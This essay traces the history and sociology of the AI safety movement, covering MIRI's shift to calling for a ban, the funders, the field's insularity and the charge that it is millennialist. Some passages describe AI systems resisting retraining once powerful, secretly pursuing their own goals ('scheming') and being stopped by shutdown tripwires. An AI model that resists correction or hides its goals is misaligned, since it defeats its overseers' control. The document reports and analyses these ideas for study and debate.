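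Until ChatGPT made AI a subject of public debate, this argument led to despair rather than political demands. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) said that it now put policy and public communication above technical research, because it had become more pessimistic about anyone learning to align AI in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop AI development. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) set the objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

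Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to the general public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers do not choose a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. Critics can reply that AI developers, unlike evolution, can look for such failures and retrain the system many times. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not help once a system is powerful enough to resist.

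Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the kind of treaty that Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2001. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, while leaving current, safe applications available. The United States and China would lead it, and inspectors would track AI chips. Tracking chips partly answers the old objection about a lone programmer in a basement, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could make the limits less effective, and that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

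Humanity has not passed Yudkowsky's nuclear test either. His estimate of the danger changed more than the difficulty of a ban did. In his 2001 example, trying to avoid all danger carried an 85.5% chance of extinction, and going ahead carried a 20% chance. If going ahead carries a 95% chance, the attempt to avoid all danger is the better choice, even though it is no more likely to work. Someone who still believes the 20% figure should reject that attempt for the reason he gave in 2001.

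MIRI now supports the kind of law its founder once planned to evade. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team called a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was due to take part in a debate at Yale that spring on whether to ban superintelligence, but his opponent's travel was delayed and the event became a talk, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). In October the institute updated a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international cooperation. The memo is relevant to the fear that a ban would only hand the lead to China. MIRI was also giving away a thousand electronic copies of the 2025 book.

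The institute has not given up on superintelligence permanently. The phrase "present methods" allows for better ones, and the draft treaty would last until development can proceed without the risks the treaty describes.

### Those who still want to go ahead

Kurzweil remains optimistic and still predicts the singularity for 2045. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, he replied that the proposal was too vague, that those who paused might fall behind those who did not, and that AI could bring great benefits in medicine and other fields. Yudkowsky had used versions of the last two arguments in 2000 and 2001.

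The movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further. It formed online in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who then wrote under a pseudonym. In its founding notes, the movement professes no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life, which is close to the attitude behind the Shiva-Singularity. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI causes deaths, which he called a form of murder. This is the old argument about 150,000 deaths a day in harsher language. But accelerationists trust markets and competition, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 was trying to win a race against a particular weapon. The resemblance does not prove that they got their views from him.

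David Wood, the British futurist who wrote Transpolitica's essay on the singularitarian stance, still calls himself a Singularitarian and holds a middle position. In his 2022 book *The Singularity Principles*, he argued that people should examine the aims and likely results of dangerous technologies in advance and that society should enforce standards on their developers. He therefore wants more political control than the young Yudkowsky did, but he does not share Yudkowsky's later near-certainty of disaster.

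### What did not change

All these people think that machines far more intelligent than humans are possible and would transform the world, and most think this could happen within decades. They disagree about whether such a machine would be kind, how hard it would be to make it kind, and whether states can cooperate. Singularitarian commitments alone therefore cannot explain the demand for a ban, because people with nearly the same commitments oppose any ban.

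Yudkowsky's reversal changed what he wanted to do about superintelligence, but it remained his top priority. In 2000 he put AI ahead of poverty and disease because he expected a superintelligence to end both, and he now does so because he expects one to kill everyone. Both rankings depend on the belief that the goals of the most intelligent system will determine everything else. He examined his youthful errors at length in 2008 but concluded that this belief was not at fault. He wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that his "ultimate flaw" was a lack of rigour, not his liking for intelligence.

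A critic can still trace a distortion to Yudkowsky's belief that power depends mainly on intelligence, and may have a better case than one who relies on the Shiva passage, which its author abandoned long ago. If power depends more on factories, experiments, laws and the cooperation of other people, then in 2000 Yudkowsky overestimated what a superintelligence could fix, and today he overestimates what it could destroy. But the critic has to show that the belief is wrong, not just that Yudkowsky has always held it, since he might have kept it because it survived his scrutiny.

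Yudkowsky's record gives outsiders a reason not to rely on his confidence. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2022 that people give too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk, partly because of his early predictions about nanotechnology. In 2000 Yudkowsky expected it to arrive by about 2010 and to destroy the world unless somebody intervened, but it did not arrive. That prediction concerned a different technology, and he was about twenty when he made it. He has since rejected much of what he wrote in that period, although he was sure of it at the time.

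## How money, careers and forums spread the priority

In its first decade the Singularity Institute was a very small charity. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, and in the same year somebody stole $118,803 from it. By late 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million in about two years to work on "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. That is roughly $100 million a year, nearly two hundred times the institute's old budget. (Transformer is a news site about AI, and Coefficient is its main funder too.)

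### The first donors

Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who helped launch the Singularity Summits, was one of the institute's most important early donors, though he may not have shared its fears. The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that he had seen no public statement from Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while the institute expected superintelligence to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought Thiel might be giving to support the Summits or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

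Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, was more committed. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, he quoted a Google developer who had told colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn wanted research on tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was his objection to them.

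Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute began distributing a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, much of it to university researchers who had never worked for the Singularity Institute.

Some of the people who funded the spread of fear about superintelligence also funded attempts to build it. Thiel was an early investor in DeepMind, and Torres told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that Yudkowsky had played an integral role in getting the company founded and funded.

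### A critic who changed his mind

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that can show good results for each dollar. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't think donating to the Singularity Institute was a good use of money, and in May 2012 he explained why in a long post on LessWrong.

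His first objection was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has been able to test them.

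He also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. In his terms, a tool works out which action would best achieve an aim and reports it to the user, while an agent also takes that action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. Programmers can almost always leave out the step of taking the action, so he expected advanced AI to arrive as a tool, which people could then use to study safety.

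Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump from specialised programs to general superintelligence. If AI improved gradually, he argued, the world might change so much along the way that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the computer existed, and thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

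He criticised the organisation as strongly as its arguments. He said it had few impressive endorsements, had set itself few tests it could fail, and seemed to believe that its people were unusually rational without having the achievements to prove it. He suspected that this belief led it to hire people who shared its assumptions and to dismiss critics as poor reasoners. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected it too. However, he called existential risk a promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to save their money for future organisations.

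The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and agreed that each complaint was either correct or something the institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. In the comments under the post, he recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, but he disagreed on the main technical point. He argued that a safe tool is not much easier to design than a safe agent, because the same mathematical mistakes ruin both.

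One commenter, a systems administrator, replied from experience that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. His reply has held up better than Karnofsky's expectation. AI companies first sold chatbots that mostly answered questions, then let them browse the web, run code and finish long tasks alone. But Karnofsky was largely right about the institute's theory, which hardly addressed the neural networks that other laboratories went on to build.

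He changed his mind slowly. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still asking the renamed institute's leaders who was doing what. By then he was also building the funder that became Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Karnofsky gave his reasons in a 2016 essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had long wondered why so few people with relevant expertise worried about AI. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain. He thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. As he got to know AI researchers better, he stopped believing they had such reasons. He also cited the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and reports from a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto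 Rico in 2015.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite what it called strong reservations about the institute's research. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence for the larger grant was a highly regarded machine-learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

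Karnofsky's change of mind is some evidence that the arguments can persuade a careful critic. But he had taken the subject seriously since at least 2010, so his view changed less than the 2012 post suggests. His main reason was that he had failed to find good counterarguments among the experts he met, and different experts might have offered some. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. He later took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, according to LessWrong's reference entry *Holden Karnofsky*. Outsiders can still learn from his reasons, but these ties mean that his later opinions can't be treated as an outsider's.

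Muehlhauser joined the staff of Open Philanthropy, where the critic who had criticised him as director also worked. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that since 2010 he had thought a superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly about how confident anyone can be.

### FTX and the present funders

For part of 2022 the field had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He set up the Future Fund, which had committed about $132 million across all its causes by the end of June. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the field, told Hendrix that some recipients thought of this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

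FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's whole staff resigned. A notice on the fund's contest for essays about AI, which had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million, warned entrants that they would probably never be paid and suggested sending their work to Open Philanthropy instead. The collapse made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which was already funding it.

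Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in this field. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies support, gave a total of just over $5 million to 11 projects in one round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Governments now fund research too, through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Much larger sums may follow. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* predicts a "torrent" of money as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI sell their shares and OpenAI's new foundation starts to make grants.

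Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Federal agencies in the United States had little interest in alignment research, so most of the early jobs would not have existed without donors who feared extinction. This is good evidence that the belief changed what people worked on, though it doesn't settle whether they were wrong to work on it. A field with one main funder is also unusually exposed to that funder's mistakes. If Coefficient overrates a line of research, dozens of organisations may overrate it too, and their agreement will look like independent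 support.

### Four channels

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, tried to describe how the AI safety field keeps itself going. Their study, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, was published in *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

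In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that the study began in 2022 by looking at what the Future Fund was paying for. It then examined four places where the community makes and passes on its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The study describes one community closely and identifies points where mistakes could spread, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show that they spread more easily there than in, say, economics.

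Career advice helps people who want to do good become researchers, policy staff or advisers themselves. Many newcomers read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours teaches them to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and lists suitable jobs. In *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*, one of its advisers reports having spoken to about 1,400 people. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes a typical route. A web developer worried about AI's effect on the trade watched a recommended video about an AI catastrophe, read more, took an introductory course in effective altruism, volunteered for two safety organisations and booked two careers calls.

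Career choice can produce agreement among specialists without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20 of 100 students think AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe and 80 do not. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second go into AI safety, the field gains ten people who expect catastrophe and four who don't. A survey would then find that 71% of these new specialists expect catastrophe, compared with 20% of the original students. Most fields select people in this way. Theologians, for example, are more likely than other people to believe in God. The effect matters more in AI safety because outsiders often cite the specialists' opinion as evidence of the danger.

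The advice can also go out of date, as Ahmed points out about the claim that AI safety is neglected. *Now what?*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises the related argument that anyone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

Forecasters combine trends, models and personal judgement into probabilities and dates that funders can use directly. A commenter on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* thought that a high enough estimate of the danger could lead the Future Fund to move nearly all its money to AI. Politicians ask for numbers too. Hendrix describes a forum at which US senator Chuck Schumer went round the room asking people for their probability of doom.

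People often repeat a probability estimate without the reasons for it. If ten forecasters each say 20% after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report, but someone who sees only the numbers may think the forecasters reached them independently. Forecasters of rain or elections soon find out when they are badly wrong. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in the same way, although forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year are easy to check.

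The research channel starts with a hypothesis, often from a forum, and ends with a paper that developers and officials may cite. Much of this work appears on LessWrong or as a preprint before any reviewer outside the community has seen it. The usual justification is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Preprints are normal throughout machine learning, where peer review is slow and overworked reviewers sometimes have a chatbot do the review.

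Researchers who already fear that AI will turn on people may read too much into odd behaviour. Transformer quotes a group of scientists who compare recent studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. Some ape researchers wanted the animals to have language and mistook ambiguous gestures for words. The critics take the risk from scheming seriously, so they want stricter controls. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the existing literature and reinvent its methods.

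In a prize competition, a sponsor offers money for essays on a question it chooses, and entering sometimes leads to a career. The sponsor also chooses the judges, so an entrant who thinks the question is misguided has a poor chance of winning. For instance, it would be hard to win a contest about when transformative AI will arrive by arguing that the concept makes no sense. But a prize is also one of the few ways for someone with a good argument to reach a large funder without knowing anyone who works there.

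### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are often described as two camps that rarely meet. Safety researchers worry about loss of control and extinction, and ethics researchers about bias, injustice and accountability. In 2026, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they picked out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then built a network linking co-authors and found that 83.1% of the links were between researchers in the same camp.

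The researchers sorted the papers by vocabulary. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that contained at least one, and had a language model remove irrelevant papers. They labeled a paper pure safety if it contained only safety keywords, pure ethics if it contained only ethics keywords, and mixed if it contained both. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed.

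The 83.1% figure seems to exclude these mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. If we count only links between authors who have stayed entirely on one side, these percentages imply 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every link between the two. That is 4.91 links out of 5.91, which matches the 83.1%. The figure therefore describes only these specialists. They are clearly separated, since random pairing would put only about half their links within a camp. But about half the authors in the network have used the vocabulary of both sides.

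Ethics researchers cluster almost as much as safety researchers do, so the figures do not show that only one camp is closed. The journal issue that carried Ahmed's study is a small example. Its editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers and that several had struggled to publish their criticisms elsewhere.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps depends on very few people. In their summary, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. In their detailed results, they report a similar figure for authors, based on the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. They repeated the measurement with the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random to see what chance would produce.

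| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs joined by a chain of five links or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The concentration is nearly as great when the labels are random. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, as in many sciences, so they would link any two groups within it. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than chance would predict.

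Keywords also don't show what people believe. Someone who tests whether an image classifier still works in fog may count as a safety researcher without having heard of Yudkowsky. There is no agreed definition of AI safety to sort by, either. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple one that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that standard, most work on biased algorithms is safety research. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights counted discrimination as a safety problem, while a Californian bill two years later used the word mainly for mass casualties and huge financial losses. The study's twelve conferences also exclude LessWrong and most preprints, where much of the community's own work appears. The study measures a division within academic AI research, and the people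 who fear extinction most may be much more or less insular than its result suggests.

### The charge of insularity

Many of those people live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, AI company staff and grantmakers often share offices, houses and friends. Transformer gives the example of METR, which tests advanced AI models and began as a project of another research centre. That centre's founder had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. But a grantmaker may find it hard to reject a friend's project, and a researcher may hesitate to criticise an idea that the main funder likes.

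David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying because it implies that nobody else has anything useful to add.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the fullest version of the charge in *Democratising Risk* (2024), arguing that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, only some of whom would be total utilitarians. On LessWrong, 62% were consequentialists. Cremer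 and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they argue that it is risky to let a small group's values decide which dangers humanity should avoid or accept when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's writers for tending to take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. They think this favours AI over climate change, because people can imagine a complete path to extinction for a machine that does not exist yet, whereas climate scientists are constrained by data. Disaster researchers instead study how a hazard combines with people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. A modest volcanic eruption, for example, can cause a global catastrophe if it cuts several vital supply lines at once. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much each process raises the overall chance of extinction, including indirectly.

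They propose that researchers study how people might die out separately from which futures are worth having, borrow methods from other fields, and let the public deliberate on which risks to run. They note that Ord named AI as the largest existential risk but recommended research on how to build it safely instead of a halt to its development. They think a group with more varied values might have chosen differently. The example is now dated because MIRI campaigns for a halt, a position it reached without any public deliberation.

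The proposal for public judgement works better for some questions than others. A citizens' assembly can decide how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines, but it can't find out whether a particular AI system will deceive its operators. The charge about values also doesn't apply to the case for AI safety based only on the interests of people alive today.

When Cremer and Kemp posted a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, they reported that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticizing the movement's central figures could cost them funding. They did not know whether the fear was justified. Even an unjustified fear can keep people from publishing criticism, and a funder would have trouble noticing that the criticism was missing.

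Defenders can reply that the community argues in public more than most. Karnofsky posted his 2012 criticism only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. Readers praised it, and the people he criticised answered under their own names. Members also criticise their own field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in the field, some of whom named insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments among the field's mistakes. But access is less equal than these examples suggest. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally in alignment is not enough to gain membership.

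Funders have also paid for disagreement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for work that might change its views on AI. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to economists who argued from financial markets that investors do not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to an essay against a popular argument that AI will suddenly become both far more capable and uncontrollable. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which skilled general forecasters had put the danger from AI well below the specialists' estimates. This spending is evidence that the community did not want only to confirm its beliefs. The prizes were small compared with the grants, though, and only a record of later grants could show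 whether any of the winners changed where the money went.

The strongest reply is that the field has grown beyond the community. Roytburg and Miller's sample of peer-reviewed papers on safety and ethics grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Over the whole period, it includes 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, about sixteen times McAleese's estimate of the number of full-time technical researchers in 2025. Some of these authors were included only because their papers matched the search keywords, and many wrote only one paper. But most of them probably owe nothing to the Extropians or LessWrong, and their work has to satisfy reviewers who don't either.

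Some academics have taken up AI safety for reasons other than its arguments. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Safety funders favour mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave some reasons why their colleagues had taken it up, including that students need advisers, that "there is free pizza" and that funders need people to give grants to.

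## The charge that the Singularity is a religious end-times story

Money and jobs may explain why a student takes up AI safety today, but not why anyone believed in the Singularity in the 1990s, when the belief brought neither. Many critics think the idea appealed to people because it retells a religious story about the end of the world. In a common Christian version, a time of terrible suffering comes, God rescues the faithful, and they live forever in a perfect world. In the Singularity story Kurzweil made famous, technology changes so fast that the old way of life ends, and people who survive until then merge with superintelligent machines and need never die. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod is usually credited with calling this the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the moment when God carries believers to safety.

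The joke does not by itself show that anyone has the wrong priorities. A more serious charge is that people who have absorbed the story, with or without the religion, misjudge risks because of it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that "implicit religious narratives" lead Toby Ord to overrate AI compared with other dangers. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. If the story had inflated his figure for AI tenfold, the correct figure would be one in a hundred, and pandemics should come first.

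### Kinds of millennialism

Hughes worked out the charge in detail in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008), which also contains Yudkowsky's main argument about AI. Hughes, a transhumanist himself, wanted to help people catch these biases in their own thinking without discouraging them from thinking about catastrophes.

Hughes borrowed three types of millennialism from historians of Christianity. Premillennialists expect the world to get much worse until God intervenes, and generally think that people can't change when this happens and can only save souls. Amillennialists think the perfect age has already begun, for example in the Church. Postmillennialists think people have to build a good society before Christ returns, a belief that inspired some campaigners against slavery. Hughes found secular versions of all three among Marxists, who might wait for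 capitalism to collapse, regard Stalin's Russia as a paradise, or organise a revolution.

He then described four biases that often accompany such beliefs. Utopians are too optimistic and apocalyptics too pessimistic. Fatalists think human action makes no difference, and messianists think one person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world. Hughes argued that all four lead people to underestimate what they could achieve together through politics.

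Singularitarian writing has many examples. Kurzweil is optimistic and thinks that wars, plagues and depressions have not slowed the trends he describes. Moravec warned that "humans who dally too long on slow Earth" might be eaten by faster minds, which resembles the fate of sinners whom God leaves behind. In 2012 Hughes called the Singularity Institute messianic because its staff hoped to protect humanity by building a benevolent superintelligence themselves, which he considered a form of magical thinking. He wrote that he had made this diagnosis in 2008, although his chapter from that year names neither Yudkowsky nor the institute.

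The scheme is so flexible that almost anyone with a strong opinion about the future fits somewhere. Optimists may count as utopians, pessimists as apocalyptics, people who do nothing as fatalists, and people who work hard as messianists. Hughes acknowledged that people can accept his four types without agreeing on whether a particular judgement is an example of one, and that the facts sometimes justify great fear, as they did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

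### Where the story came from

In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, the physicist Richard Jones traces the idea to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot. Joachim taught that history passes through three ages in a fixed order, and that the third, a thousand-year reign of the saints, was about to begin. Following the historian Norman Cohn, Jones credits Joachim with the pattern behind later theories of historical inevitability, including Marx's.

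Jones thinks this way of thinking reached transhumanists by two routes. One was through British Marxist scientists between the world wars. One of these scientists, J. D. Bernal, who had grown up Catholic, imagined in 1929 that humanity might end as "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation". The other route was Russian Cosmism, a philosophy founded by the nineteenth-century mystic Nikolai Fyodorov. He wanted people to control every atom so that they could resurrect their ancestors and settle them on other worlds. His ideas influenced the rocketry pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

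This history is good evidence that people had similar hopes long before computers, but weaker evidence that the Extropians got theirs from these sources. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of them. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci makes the stronger causal claim that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and in uploading minds results from "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs".

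Hughes's examples make that claim harder to accept. Buddhist scriptures describe a coming age in which people live for thousands of years in perfect weather and trees in the public squares supply whatever they need. This idea did not come from the Bible. Perhaps similar stories appear in many places because most people want to avoid death and hard work. In that case, a transhumanist could have the same hopes as a medieval peasant without having inherited them.

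Whatever its source, an end-times story that shapes the community's priorities should lead members to overrate sudden change, treat the outcome as fated, trust a small group of rescuers, and neglect ordinary politics.

### Sudden change

In 2000, Yudkowsky overestimated the likelihood of sudden change, as his forecasts for 2010 showed. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030, which has not passed yet, and AI now does enough AI research that a rapid transformation is not an obvious fantasy.

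Hughes's chapter also cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that most people who predict an escape from death through computers expect it within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil's date of 2045 fits this pattern if his plans for staying healthy work, since he would be 97. The pattern suggests wishful thinking, but a young person who honestly expects something within forty years will also expect to see it.

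LessWrong's survey is a better test. Its respondents were 32 on average in 2024, and their median date for the Singularity was 2040. If they were choosing the latest date they could hope to live to see, the median should have been around 2070. Many also fear the Singularity, which gives them a reason to want it to come later. Their estimates may still be wrong, but hope of escaping death does not explain them well.

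The prediction also fails for many ordinary members. Only about a third of the World Transhumanist Association's members expected an abrupt upheaval by 2040, and barely half of those who supported Singularitarianism by name expected one by 2050.

### Fate

Jones considers technological determinism the most harmful idea transhumanists inherited from millennialism. He argues that people who think progress is inevitable will not do the hard work it requires.

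In the comments under Jones's essay, one transhumanist granted that a Facebook group had put "The victory of transhumanism is inevitable" on its banner, but pointed out that the movement's own FAQ covered existential risk and uncertain futures at length. Another wrote that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans rather than predictions. Jones partly agreed with the first reply, but said he was mainly interested in how transhumanism affects the wider culture, where Kurzweil sells far more books than the subtler writers do. That is a good reason to criticise Kurzweil, but it makes the charge less relevant to the people who decide which research to fund.

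The young Yudkowsky was partly a fatalist. He thought people could choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first, but he concluded that they should work as hard as possible, the opposite of what Jones's argument implies. MIRI's later "die with dignity" announcement came closer to fatalism, but within two years the institute was campaigning for governments to stop AI development, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

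Religious believers can also treat a prophecy as conditional. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city, they repent, and God spares them. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) applied Hughes's warnings to Cannon's fellow Mormons. Cannon thought too many of them saw the terrible prophecies about the end as inevitable, even though scripture gave them precedents for reading such prophecies as calls to prevent what they describe. MIRI's warnings may therefore resemble prophecy without being fatalistic.

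### Rescuers

The third prediction fits the early community best. In 1999 Yudkowsky selected the members of his list himself, and a year later he planned for a few programmers to transform the world, in secret if necessary. The Singularity Institute was trying to act for all of humanity with a staff that could fit in one house. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, the AI would follow everyone's wishes, but a few people would still build it and switch it on.

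MIRI no longer thinks that it or anyone else can safely do this with present methods. However, some AI companies justify building very powerful systems by arguing that others will do so anyway, so careful developers should be at the frontier. This argument is much closer to messianism in Hughes's sense than a campaign for a treaty is. Companies that predict superintelligence can also spend billions of dollars trying to build it, whereas earlier millennialists, such as the followers of William Miller, an American preacher who predicted that Christ would return in the 1840s, could only wait.

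A group that thinks it has a special role may be right. Hughes mentioned Gandhi and Einstein as individuals who did have one, and in the early 2000s the institute's staff could point out that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. But a group's sense of mission is a bias if the group lacks the skills the mission requires, and the institute had little evidence that it had them.

### Ordinary politics

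Hughes thought messianists want the public to approve of their mission but have little interest in winning support for a policy. This describes the Singularitarians of 2000 well, since Yudkowsky wanted them to fight or evade regulation.

This criticism fits the present community much less well. MIRI now drafts treaties and comments on bills. PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, has a US branch whose director has demonstrated on Capitol Hill (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Both groups are trying to influence governments, though the policies they want may be wrong.

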